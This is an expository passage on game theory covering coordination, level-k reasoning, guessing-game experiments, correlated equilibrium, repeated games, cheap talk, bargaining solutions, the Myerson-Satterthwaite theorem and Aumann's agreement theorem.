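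With three or more players, conjectures can fail to form a Nash equilibrium in two more ways. Ann and Bob may have different conjectures about Carol, so that no single mixed strategy describes what the others expect of her. Carol may also think that Ann's and Bob's actions are correlated, whereas players in a Nash equilibrium choose independently. Aumann and Brandenburger's second theorem rules out both by also assuming that the players have a common prior and that their conjectures are common knowledge. Everyone must still know the payoffs and know that all the players are rational, but these facts need not be common knowledge.

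They show with an example that the new premises can't be dropped. Ann and Bob play matching pennies, while Carol chooses between a bet that pays 3 if the coins match and a safe payment of 2. In the only equilibrium, Ann and Bob mix evenly and independently, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Carol takes the safe payment. Suppose instead that Carol thinks each coin is equally likely to show either side but that they match with probability 3/4. The bet is now worth 2.25 to her, so she takes it. All three players agree about Ann's coin, about Bob's coin and about what Carol will do, yet they are not in equilibrium. Without a common prior, this can happen even when all their conjectures are common knowledge. It can also happen with a common prior when everyone knows the conjectures, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on up to any finite level.

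It is harder to explain how anyone could come to know another person's conjecture. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows which statistics about customers' bargaining the salesman has seen, and so knows what he expects of her. They caution against making too much of this example. It relies on records of a large population, which two drivers in a single game of Chicken don't have. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach equilibrium by chance without knowing much about each other. The theorems don't explain how players who start out uncertain would gain the knowledge they need, and when a game has several equilibria, the conditions can hold at any of them.

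### Hi-Lo, team reasoning and focal points

In the Hi-Lo game, Ann and Bob each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and 0 if their choices differ. Their interests coincide, and almost anyone would say that both should choose High.

This is hard to derive from best responses. If Ann gives a probability *q* to Bob choosing High, then High is worth 2*q* to her and Low is worth 1 − *q*, so Low is her best response whenever *q* is below 1/3. She may well think *q* is that low if she believes that Bob expects her to choose Low, and he can reason in the same way. Low is therefore rationalizable, and both choosing Low is an equilibrium. This equilibrium also satisfies Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions, as long as each player is certain that the other will choose Low and knows that the other is equally certain about them. A player can conclude from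 rationality only that High is right if the other is likely enough to choose it.

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden thought that the players were asking the wrong question, which was "What should I do, given what the other will probably do?" A team reasoner instead asks "What should we do?" and then does their own part. If Ann and Bob reason as a team, they rank the four combinations of choices by how good each is for the pair. Both choosing High ranks first, so each chooses High without needing to predict the other's choice. Bacharach thought the switch to "we" was psychological and depended on how people frame their situation, while Sugden put more weight on the assurance that the other team members will reason the same way.

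The need for assurance brings back some of the original difficulty. Suppose Ann gives probability *w* to Bob being a team reasoner and thinks that he will otherwise choose Low. High is then worth 2*w* to her and Low is worth 1 − *w*, so as an individual she should choose High only if *w* is above 1/3. Neither player's rationality guarantees that. Still, 1/3 is a low threshold, and team reasoning explains why High seems obvious, which best-response reasoning does not. Team reasoning is harder to justify in the prisoner's dilemma, where it recommends cooperation even though defecting pays more whatever the other player does.

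Another reply relies on what Thomas Schelling called a *focal point*, an option that stands out so clearly that each person expects the others to choose it. High stands out because it has the higher payoff. Bernheim objects that an option helps people coordinate only if they all recognize that it stands out. He uses Schelling's example of two people who must meet in New York without having arranged a place. Two natives go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists go to the Empire State Building. But if a native has to meet a tourist, and each knows where the other would usually go, neither place stands out. Hi-Lo is easier because both players have the same payoffs and can see them. It is still a fact about their psychology that they attend to these payoffs and expect each other to act on them.

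### Models with limited depth of reasoning

*Level-k* models replace common belief in rationality with a fixed number of steps. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others at all, and usually chooses at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In the guessing game, random guesses average 50. Level 1 therefore guesses two thirds of 50, or 33.3, level 2 guesses 22.2 and level 3 guesses 14.8. (These figures ignore the small effect of a player's own guess on the average.)

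A level-3 player in this model thinks that everyone else is at level 2, which is hardly realistic. In a *cognitive hierarchy* model, players expect a mixture of all the levels below their own, in their true relative proportions. Theorists usually take the proportions from a Poisson distribution, which needs only one number, the average level. If the average is 1.5, there are one and a half times as many level-1 players as level-0 players, so a level-2 player expects 40 percent of the others to be at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. Their average guess is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and level 2 guesses 26.7. Level 3 guesses about 23.9. Guesses fall much more slowly than in the level-k model because even high-level players expect some of the others to guess at random.

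*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) combines the two models in one formula. A level-*k* player multiplies the true frequency of each lower level *h* by *p*^(*k*−*h*), then rescales these weights to add up to 1. At *p* = 1 this gives the cognitive hierarchy model. As *p* approaches 0, almost all the weight falls on the level just below the player's own, as in the level-*k* model. With *p* at 0.5 and the same average level of 1.5, a level-2 player gives level 1 three times the weight of level 0, so guesses 25.

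These models also give an answer in Hi-Lo. If level 0 chooses at random, High is worth 1 to a level-1 player and Low is worth 0.5, so level 1 and every higher level choose High. The answer depends entirely on what level 0 does. If level-0 players chose Low with probability above 2/3, every higher level would choose Low.

Deeper reasoning doesn't always bring players closer to equilibrium. In Chicken, a level-1 driver expects the other to choose at random. Swerving then has an expected payoff of 4 and going straight 3.5, so the driver swerves. Under the level-k model, level 2 then goes straight, level 3 swerves, and higher levels keep alternating. Two level-2 drivers crash, and so do a level-2 and a level-4 driver.

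In both models, each player believes that everyone else reasons less deeply, which can't be true of all of them. If everyone in the guessing game adopts the level-2 rule, they all guess 22.2 and are all wrong about how deeply the others reason. The models can therefore describe how people think, but they don't provide a way of thinking that would still be accurate if everyone adopted it.

### Guessing games in the laboratory

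In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) ran the guessing game with groups of 15 to 18 people, seated far apart in a classroom. The target was half the average guess in three sessions, two thirds of it in four, and four thirds of it in three. Each group played four rounds. The closest guess in each round won 20 German marks (about $13 at the time), split between any players who tied. After every round, the experimenters wrote all the guesses, the average and the target on the blackboard.

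In the two-thirds sessions, the 67 subjects' first guesses averaged 36.73, and nobody chose 0. About 10 percent guessed above 67, which can never be better than guessing 66.7. Nagel found that almost half the guesses were close to the level-k predictions for level 1 or level 2, and that in all the sessions only 6 to 10 percent were at level 3 or higher. The best guess would have been about 25, so a player who followed the elimination argument all the way to 0 would have been much further off than one who stopped after two steps from 50.

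The median guess in the four two-thirds sessions fell from between 28 and 35 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth, but Nagel found little sign that the subjects were reasoning more deeply. When she measured steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, two steps remained the most common depth in every round. Most subjects took about as many steps as before, but from a lower starting point. Level 3 did become more frequent, rising from 12 percent in the second round to 25 percent in the fourth. Nagel thought the changes were better fitted by a simple rule in which players who had guessed too high, relative to the previous average, aimed lower next time, and those who had guessed too low aimed higher.

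Rationalizability can predict very little even when behaviour is quite regular. Seel and Tsakas calculate that every whole number was rationalizable in Nagel's sessions with a target of four thirds of the average, yet 59 percent of the subjects chose 100 in the third round and 68 percent in the fourth.

In a later experiment, John Duffy and Nagel replaced the mean with the median to reduce the influence of extreme guesses. First-round guesses didn't differ significantly between the two versions, and fourth-round guesses were slightly lower with the median. Another version let subjects choose any number, positive or negative, which removed the midpoint of 50 as a natural place to start. This is a problem for level-k models, whose predictions all depend on the starting point. In experiments with other games, subjects often failed to best-respond even to their own reported beliefs.

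A low level in these experiments doesn't have to mean limited reasoning. Someone who understands the elimination perfectly should still guess about 25 if they expect the others to average 37. The two-player version of the game helps separate limited reasoning from beliefs about others. With two players, the lower guess is always closer to two thirds of the average, so 0 never loses, whatever the other player guesses. A subject who chooses a higher number in this version has misunderstood the game.

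A guess of 35 could come from someone who has thought one step ahead, or from someone who has reasoned much further but doubts that the others have. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) studies the reasoning directly, through the messages that team members write to one another about what their team should choose. A player who expects everyone to choose about 50 to 55, and suggests 35 in response, counts as level 1, because the message shows no awareness that the others might be strategic too. A level 2 player recognizes that others also best-respond, and may have to guess how many of them do.

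## What agents can coordinate on with and without binding agreements

If players could agree on what to do, they would no longer have to guess how the others reason. In Chicken, Ann and Bob would gladly agree to both swerve, which gives each of them 6. But a driver who is sure the other will swerve gets 7 by going straight, so the agreement fails in a single game unless something outside the game enforces it.

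Game theory has separate frameworks for situations with and without binding agreements. In the *cooperative* framework, any group of players can form a *coalition* and bind its members to a joint plan, and theorists ask which agreement the players will reach. Von Neumann and Morgenstern based their theory of games with many players on these coalitions. Nash's *noncooperative* framework assumes that players cannot form such coalitions. They can still cooperate, but their agreements must be *self-enforcing*, which means that each player must have their own reason to keep the agreement.

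Negotiation consists of moves, such as offers, refusals and threats, so a theorist can treat it as part of a larger noncooperative game. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) derived a solution for cooperative games in two ways, first from axioms about the general properties a solution should have, and then from a model of the negotiation as a noncooperative game. The *Nash program* is the attempt to extend this approach to the rest of cooperative theory by showing that each cooperative solution is also the equilibrium of some negotiation.

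### Private recommendations

Chicken shows how much players can gain when nobody enforces their agreements. In the mixed equilibrium, Ann and Bob each expect 14/3, or about 4.67. They could instead agree to toss a coin in public, with Ann going straight on heads, Bob going straight on tails, and the other swerving. Neither would gain by breaking this agreement, because both results of the toss lead to an equilibrium. They would never crash, but they would never both swerve either, and each would expect only (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5.

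The drivers do better if each learns only part of the result. In an example from Aumann, a device picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately shows each driver an instruction. If Ann's instruction is to go straight, she knows that Bob's is to swerve, so she gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by swerving. If hers is to swerve, Bob is equally likely to have received either instruction. Swerving has an expected payoff of (6 + 2)/2 = 4, and going straight has one of 7/2 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey either instruction, and each has an expected payoff of (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5.

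Aumann called such an arrangement a *correlated equilibrium*. Each player receives a private recommendation drawn from a known joint distribution, and no player gains by disobeying if the others obey. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent.

The incentive constraints also limit the drivers' expected payoffs. Let *p* be the probability that the device tells both to swerve, and let *q* be the probability of each outcome in which only one swerves. A driver obeys an instruction to swerve only if 6*p* + 2*q* is at least 7*p*, so *p* can be at most 2*q*. If the device never recommends a crash, *p* + 2*q* = 1, so *p* can be at most 1/2. Setting *p* to 1/2 and *q* to 1/4 gives each driver an expected payoff of 6 × 1/2 + 7 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/4 = 5.25, the highest in any correlated equilibrium that treats the drivers alike.

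| Arrangement in Chicken | Both swerve | Exactly one swerves | Crash | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public coin toss | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 4.67 |
| Aumann's correlated equilibrium | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 5 |
| Best symmetric correlated equilibrium | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 5.25 |
| Binding agreement | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The recommendations must stay private. If Ann could see Bob's instruction, she would go straight whenever both were told to swerve. This makes the arrangement hard to reproduce through open conversation. A mediator can collect information from each player and pass on only part of it, which players talking informally may be unable to do (Farrell and Rabin, 1996, *Cheap Talk*). But the drivers can replace the public coin by talking. Each says "odd" or "even" at the same moment, and they play one equilibrium if the words match and the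 other if they differ.

In the prisoner's dilemma a mediator achieves nothing, because a player would disobey any recommendation to cooperate.

Any private information the players have can take the place of the device in a correlated equilibrium. Aumann proved that if Ann and Bob share a common prior and it is common knowledge that both are rational, their actions follow the distribution of a correlated equilibrium. This holds because each player already chooses the best action given everything they know, so neither could gain by switching actions based only on which one they had chosen.

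With a common prior, common belief in rationality limits the probability of a crash to at most 1/5, whereas without one it doesn't rule out even a crash with probability 1. Ann is willing to go straight only if the outcome in which she alone goes straight is at least twice as likely as a crash, and the same is true of Bob. Together, these two outcomes must therefore be at least four times as likely as a crash.

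Aumann's result therefore depends on how plausible the common prior is. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Games*, instead reached correlated equilibrium from joint coherence, the requirement that the players' choices and stated beliefs never let an outside observer make a sure profit by betting against them as a group. They weakened the common prior assumption and treated it as something to prove instead of an axiom.

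### What repetition adds

Ann and Bob can do more without a contract if they expect to meet again. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who uses the *grim trigger* strategy cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. If both use it, each receives 3 in every round, for a total of 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. A player who defects gets 5 now but only 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

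3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

If δ represents only the chance of another round, cooperation requires the game to be at least as likely to continue as to stop. The threat is credible because a player who expects the other to defect forever can do no better than defect too. But if both players know which round is the last, they defect in it because no later round remains in which to punish them. Cooperating in the second-to-last round therefore earns no reward, so they defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

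Grim trigger also ends cooperation for good if Bob mistakes one of Ann's moves for a defection. The players could instead punish a defection for a fixed number of rounds and then start again, but this requires more patience. A defector gains an extra 2 immediately and loses 2 in each round of punishment. One round is never enough to deter defection, because a discounted loss of 2 is smaller than an immediate gain of 2. Two rounds are enough if δ + δ² is at least 1, which means δ must be at least about 0.62.

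In repeated Chicken, the drivers can get the full 6 each. They both swerve until one goes straight, and from then on they play the equilibrium in which the driver who broke the agreement swerves and the other goes straight. A driver who breaks the agreement gains 1 in that round but loses 4 in every later round, so neither driver benefits from breaking it if the discount factor δ is at least 1/5.

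The *folk theorem* generalizes these examples. Theorists gave it this name because many of them knew it before anyone published it. For each player, find the lowest payoff that the other can hold them to when they respond as best they can. It is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in Chicken. Now take any combination of average payoffs that the players could produce by some pattern of play and that gives each of them more than this minimum. If the players can observe each other's actions and are patient enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium with those average payoffs. (With three or more players, some versions of the theorem need a further technical condition.)

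In his Nobel lecture, Aumann credited the theory of repeated games with explaining altruism, trust, loyalty, revenge and threats among players who care only about their own payoffs. The folk theorem makes this a weak explanation, because the theory is also compatible with their absence. Two players who defect in every round are in equilibrium however patient they are. In another equilibrium, Bob always cooperates and Ann cooperates only in every second round, and both defect forever once either departs from this pattern. Ann averages 4 per round and Bob 1.5, and neither gains by breaking the pattern if δ is at least 0.85. Bob would much prefer that both always cooperate, but if he defects to insist on it, he ends up with 1 per round. The players still need some way to settle on one of the many equilibria.

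### Talking before playing

The obvious way to settle on an equilibrium is to talk. Economists call talk *cheap* when it doesn't directly affect payoffs and binds nobody. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to a statement such as Ann telling Bob "I will choose High" in the Hi-Lo game. The statement is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Ann's statement passes both tests. If Bob believes her, he chooses High and so should she, and if she were planning to choose Low, she would want him to expect Low. Her statement therefore solves a problem that rationality alone could not. Farrell and Rabin think game theorists have paid too much attention to focal points, since people who need to coordinate can usually talk, and an agreement made for the occasion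 tends to suit them better than whatever stands out.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. The speaker would rather defect even if the listener believed the promise, and wants the listener to cooperate whatever the speaker plans to do.

Chicken is less clear-cut. "I will go straight" is self-committing, because if Bob believes it, he swerves and Ann does best to go straight. But it isn't self-signalling, because even if she planned to swerve, she would want him to believe it, since she gets 6 when he swerves and 2 when he doesn't. Bob has the same reason to announce that he will go straight, and if both announce it, their announcements don't settle who swerves. Farrell and Rabin cite a result by Rabin that, with enough rounds of talk, each player's expected payoff in every plausible equilibrium is at least what they would get in the other player's favourite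 Nash equilibrium. In Chicken this guarantees only 2, which a driver could secure without talking by swerving.

Aumann's objection concerned games in which the players agree about which equilibrium is best. In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), he used a version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. They get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the one hunting stag gets 0 and the one hunting rabbits gets 8. Both hunting stag and both hunting rabbits are equilibria, but stag is risky because a hunter should choose it only if the probability that the other does so is at least 7/8.

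Suppose the hunters meet beforehand and agree to hunt stag. Each wants the other to hunt stag, whether or not he intends to keep the agreement himself. If he keeps it, the other hunting stag raises his payoff from 0 to 9, and if he breaks it, from 7 to 8. He would therefore make the same promise either way, so Aumann concluded that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness 1998, *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*).

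Joseph Farrell replied that the strength of Aumann's argument depends on when the speaker decides what to do. The argument is compelling if the hunter chooses before speaking, because the message can't affect that choice. But speaking first may change the speaker's own incentives, since a hunter who expects the other to believe the promise gets 9 by keeping it and only 8 by breaking it. Farrell thought the outcome was unclear in that case, and he and Rabin later suspected that talk would do a good deal to get the hunters to hunt the stag.

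Charness tested both views with 162 participants in Barcelona. They played ten rounds with randomly changing partners, using three sets of payoffs, one of which was Aumann's multiplied by ten. When one player in each pair sent a written message before choosing, 95 percent of the messages announced stag, and 94 percent of the players who received one of these hunted stag. Both players hunted stag in 86 percent of pairs, overall and with Aumann's payoffs alone. Without messages, the figure was only 19 percent.

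Charness also ran sessions in which the sender chose an action before writing the message, and the receiver knew this. After a message announcing stag, both players hunted stag in only 46 percent of cases, and the results were not statistically distinguishable from those without messages. This supports Farrell's distinction and suggests that people don't always notice the problem Aumann pointed out unless the order of events draws attention to it. In a prisoner's dilemma with messages, 80 percent of senders announced cooperation but 90 percent of all choices were defections, so written promises didn't make people cooperative in general.

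Charness reports that messages helped much less in a stag hunt experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton, in which both players sent messages at the same time. Players announced stag 81 percent of the time but hunted it only 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without messages. The risk of hunting stag alone can't explain why messages helped less, because the 7/8 threshold was the same in both experiments.

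Talk also has a limited role in choosing among the equilibria of a repeated game. When Ann proposes that both use grim trigger, she benefits from Bob's first act of cooperation even if she plans to defect at once, because she then gets 5 instead of 1. Farrell and Rabin make this point about two firms that discuss restricting output to raise prices. In principle, a firm learns nothing from the other's proposal. Competition law nevertheless discourages such conversations, and Farrell and Rabin think experiments and common sense generally support the law.

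### Coalitions that can always be outbid

A contract would remove doubt about whether the hunters will keep their word, but someone still has to choose its terms. With three or more players, every possible contract may leave some group able to do better under a different one.

Cooperative theory describes such situations by a *characteristic function*, which lists what every possible coalition can achieve (Ray, *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements*). In the simplest case, it assigns each coalition a single number, its worth, which the members can divide among themselves as they like. The *core* is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on for all its members by acting alone.

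Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol must divide $90 by majority vote. Any two of them can take the whole sum, so for a division to be in the core, each pair's shares must add up to at least $90. Adding the conditions for the three pairs gives $270 and counts each person's share twice, so the three shares must total at least $135. There is only $90 to divide, so the core is empty.

Whatever division is proposed, some pair can do better by making its own agreement. If all three plan to take 30 each, Ann and Bob can agree to take 45 each. Carol can then offer Bob 60 and keep 30 for herself. Ann can respond by offering Carol 45, and so on. A court that enforces the first contract anyone signs would stop this, but the result would then depend on who signs first, which the characteristic function does not specify. If a pair could secure only 60 or less, the equal division would be in the core, because each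 pair would already have 60.

### The Nash bargaining solution

With only two players, no third party can tempt one of them away, but they still have to choose among many possible agreements. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, treated bargaining as a two-person game and derived a unique answer from a few general assumptions. The data are the pairs of payoffs that the two could reach by agreement and the *disagreement point*, which is what each gets if they fail to agree. The solution must satisfy four axioms:

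- No other agreement is better for both players.
- If the situation is symmetric, both players get the same.
- Changing the units or the zero point of a player's payoff scale doesn't change the agreement.
- Removing agreements that the players wouldn't have chosen anyway doesn't change the agreement either.

Only one rule satisfies all four. It selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point.

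In Chicken, if the drivers would otherwise play the mixed equilibrium, each gains 6 − 14/3 = 4/3 by agreeing that both will swerve. No other agreement gives a larger product of gains, so the Nash solution is 6 each. But if they would otherwise play the equilibrium in which Ann goes straight, she already gets 7, the highest payoff in the game, and has no reason to sign an agreement. If the payoffs are in money and Bob can pay her, a contract for both to swerve raises their total from 9 to 12. The Nash solution splits the extra 3 equally, so Ann ends up with 8.5 and Bob with 3.5. A player who has an advantage without an agreement therefore keeps it when binding agreements are possible.

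Attitudes to risk also affect the division. Suppose Ann and Bob divide $100 and get nothing if they disagree. Ann's payoff is the money she receives, while Bob's is the square root of the money he receives, which makes him averse to risk. If Ann receives *x* dollars, the product of their payoffs is *x* × √(100 − *x*). This is largest when *x* is about 66.7, so Ann gets two thirds of the money.

A simplified version of Nash's negotiation model leads to the same division. Ann and Bob each write down a demand. Both get what they asked for if the demands add up to no more than 100, and otherwise they get nothing. Every exact division of the money is an equilibrium of this game. If Bob demands 30, Ann does best to demand 70, and vice versa. To narrow down the equilibria, suppose the players are slightly unsure how much money there is. Each then weighs a larger demand against a higher chance of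 getting nothing, and each extra dollar demanded raises that chance by the same amount for both. In equilibrium, one more dollar must raise Ann's payoff by the same percentage as it would raise Bob's. This is also the condition for maximizing the product of their payoffs, so as the uncertainty shrinks, their demands approach the Nash solution.

Serrano (2020) surveys many successes of the Nash program, including negotiation procedures that lead to the Nash solution, the core and several other cooperative solutions. Hardly anyone has tried to find such a procedure for the stable set, von Neumann and Morgenstern's own solution. But different procedures lead to different solutions, and sometimes a single change to the procedure changes the solution. In work by Fiaccadori that Serrano describes, two players take turns making offers. They reach the Nash solution when they lose little by disagreeing,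 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution when they lose a lot. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both players the same fraction of the highest payoff each could hope for. In the example with $100, Ann gets about $61.80 under this solution, instead of $66.70 under the Nash solution.

The program therefore replaces the question of which agreement players will reach with the question of which procedure they will use to negotiate. Another limitation, Serrano notes, is that the procedures usually depend on what each coalition can achieve, so a planner who lacks this information can't use them directly. Many can be adapted to avoid this problem.

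### Contracts between people with private information

So far the players have known how much each of them would gain from an agreement. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that when they don't know this, even perfectly enforced contracts may not secure every worthwhile trade. In their model, a seller owns an object that a buyer may want. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not to the other. An *efficient* arrangement would transfer the object whenever it is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

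The *revelation principle* lets a theorist prove that an outcome is impossible under every bargaining procedure by studying only honest mechanisms, in which both traders tell the truth about their values. A coordinator can reproduce any equilibrium of any bargaining game by asking both traders for their values in confidence, working out what each would have done in that equilibrium with the value they report, and carrying out the result. Neither trader gains by lying to the coordinator, since it would be like choosing a worse strategy in the original game. So any outcome that is possible under some procedure is also possible under an honest mechanism.

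Myerson and Satterthwaite then show that no mechanism can meet four requirements at once. Honest reports must be an equilibrium, each trader who knows their own value must expect not to lose by taking part, no outsider may add money, and the outcome must be efficient. They assume that the two values are independent, that each is spread over an interval without gaps, and that the intervals overlap.

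The reason is easiest to see when both values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The buyer's value is higher half the time, by 1/3 on average, so efficient trade creates an expected gain of 1/6. Under efficient trade, a buyer with value *v* gets the object with probability *v*, the chance that the seller's value is lower. She could pretend that her value is slightly lower and trade on the terms meant for such a buyer, though the object is worth more to her. For her to report her value honestly, her expected gain must rise with her value at a rate equal to her probability of trading. A buyer with value 0 must not expect to lose, so a buyer with value *v* must expect to gain at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, the seller must also expect to gain at least 1/6 on average. Together they need 1/3, but trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have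 to supply the other 1/6.

Without a subsidy, the traders have to give up some worthwhile trades. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best mechanism in the uniform case transfers the object only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The expected gain is then 9/64, compared with 1/6 under full efficiency. More than two fifths of the worthwhile trades don't happen, but these are the least valuable, so the traders lose only about 16 percent of the gain.

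A simple game studied by Chatterjee and Samuelson achieves this maximum. The buyer and seller each name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, a seller with value *s* asks 2*s*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. If the object is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, the seller asks about 0.58 and the buyer offers 0.55, so they don't trade, even though both would have gained at a price of 0.6.

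An even simpler method is to fix the price at 1/2 and let them trade if both agree. Neither has a reason to lie, and the expected gain is 1/8, three quarters of the efficient amount. More generally, McAfee (2007) found in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that private information eliminates at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.

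All four demands matter. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already shown that honest and efficient trade is possible without a subsidy if traders who know their own values can be required to take part even when they expect to lose. Traders could accept such a contract before learning their values, since both can gain from it on average. The assumption that each trader's possible values have no gaps between them also matters. If the object is worth either 1 or 4 to the seller and either 0 or 3 to the buyer, with equal probabilities, a fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile trade.

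Cramton and colleagues showed in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987) that partners who privately know what their business is worth to them can transfer it to the one who values it most, provided that none of them owns too large a share. A partner who may end up either buying or selling has less to gain from overstating or understating the value. Garratt and Pycia found in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2014) that one buyer and one seller can sometimes trade efficiently when the value they place on the object depends on how much money they have. The conference version also cites a series of results showing that inefficiency tends to disappear as the number of buyers and sellers grows, so in this kind of market large numbers tend to make the problem easier, as von Neumann and Morgenstern hoped.

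The theorem also assumes that traders play an equilibrium. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) replaces this assumption with level-k reasoning, where the choice of mechanism affects the accuracy of traders' beliefs about each other. The revelation principle may then no longer cover every mechanism. If the designer uses only mechanisms in which level-k traders want to be honest, the best ones resemble Myerson and Satterthwaite's, except that they also exploit the traders' predictable mistakes.

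Farrell and Rabin report that buyers and sellers in experiments by Valley, Thompson, Gibbons and Bazerman did better than the theorem allows when they could talk before bargaining. Farrell and Rabin attribute this to some people telling the truth even when they have an incentive to lie.

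## Reports and agreement among agents with different interests

The coordinator in Myerson and Satterthwaite's argument sets the terms of trade so that each trader does best by reporting honestly. Nobody does this in ordinary conversation, so a listener has to judge how much to trust a report given what the speaker wants. In the simplest case, both speakers are honest and each can rely on the other's honesty. Even then, they should learn far more from each other than most people expect.

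### Agreeing to disagree

A *posterior* is the probability an agent gives to an event after learning something. In 1976 Aumann proved that two agents cannot "agree to disagree" about the probability of an event if they have a common prior, update it by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's posteriors. Their posteriors must be equal, even if neither agent knows the other's evidence.

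The proof uses the cells from Aumann's model of knowledge. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for an event is *p* and Bob's is *q*. The states that can be reached from the actual state by a chain of steps, each within one of Ann's or Bob's cells, form a set made up of whole cells of Ann's. Her posterior is *p* in each of these cells. The prior probability of the event given the set is a weighted average of those posteriors, so it is also *p*. The set is also made up of whole cells of Bob's, so by the same argument the probability under his prior is *q*. Ann and Bob share a prior, so *p* = *q*.

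An example of Aumann's, retold here with a fair four-sided die, shows why the posteriors must be common knowledge. Ann learns whether the result is in the lower half (1 or 2) or the upper half (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is a 4. Each then assigns a probability to the result being either 1 or 4. If the die shows 1, Ann's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Ann knows Bob's posterior because she knows the result isn't 4, and Bob knows Ann's because it is 1/2 whichever half she saw. They still disagree, because their posteriors aren't common knowledge. Bob can't rule out a 3, and if the result were 3, Ann would think that he might have seen a 4 and be certain that the result was 1 or 4.

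Now let them announce their posteriors in turn.

| Announcement | What the listener can infer |
|---|---|
| Ann: 1/2 | Nothing, since she would say this whatever the result |
| Bob: 1/3 | The result isn't 4 (Ann knew this, but now it is common knowledge) |
| Ann: 1/2 | The result isn't 3, since she would then have said 0 |
| Bob: 1/2 | They agree |

Ann's second announcement is the same as her first, yet it changes Bob's mind, because she made it after hearing him.

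John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that exchanges like this always end in agreement if the number of states is finite. Announcements can rule out only finitely many states, so eventually no further announcement would rule out any. The posteriors are then common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

Rational people can reach agreement by a path that looks odd. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) show in *Rational Dialogues* that almost any finite series of alternating opinions could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational people. The only exception is a series in which one person claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. In one example, both speakers give a probability of 1/4 twice and then both give 3/4. An outsider who hears two people repeat themselves therefore can't conclude that either is irrational, and a short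 transcript can hardly ever refute the theory that both speakers are rational.

Agreement also doesn't mean that the agents have pooled what they know. Suppose Ann and Bob each see one of two fair coins and want to know whether the coins match. Both say the probability is 1/2, so they agree at once and neither learns anything, though together they know the answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition, called *rectangle substitutes*, under which this can't happen. Roughly, each agent's information must become less useful once the other's is available. In the coin example, each agent's information is useless until the other's is available. Under the condition, agents who nearly agree are also close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything they know, and they stay close to agreement if they keep talking.

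### How long agreement takes

*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that two people can reach approximate agreement without an impossibly long conversation, however much each of them knows, although Aaronson had expected the opposite. If Ann and Bob take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages before their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, they need at most 64 messages to come within 1/4 of each other with probability at least 3/4.

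The proof tracks the average square of an agent's estimate over all the states that were possible at the start. After Bob hears Ann's estimate and updates his own, the average square of his estimate exceeds the average square of hers by the average squared difference between the two estimates. As long as the estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises this average by more than δε². Estimates never exceed 1, so the average can't either, which limits the number of messages to 1/(δε²).

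The messages can also be short. Ann need only say whether her estimate is well above, well below or close to that of an imaginary onlooker who hears the whole conversation but has no private information. Using these short messages multiplies the limit by a large constant, but the limit still doesn't depend on how much the agents know. The calculations are a bigger obstacle. Aaronson devised a procedure that agents with limited computing power could follow, but its running time grows so fast as ε shrinks that he calls the procedure impractical.

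This model is far from real arguments. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 percent, and Ann, after hearing him, says 90 percent. In the model, she should expect her reply to move him, on average, all the way to 90 percent, because her estimate already takes his into account and he will know this. People don't usually enter arguments expecting that, and Aaronson concluded that lasting disagreement must come mainly from differences between people's priors.

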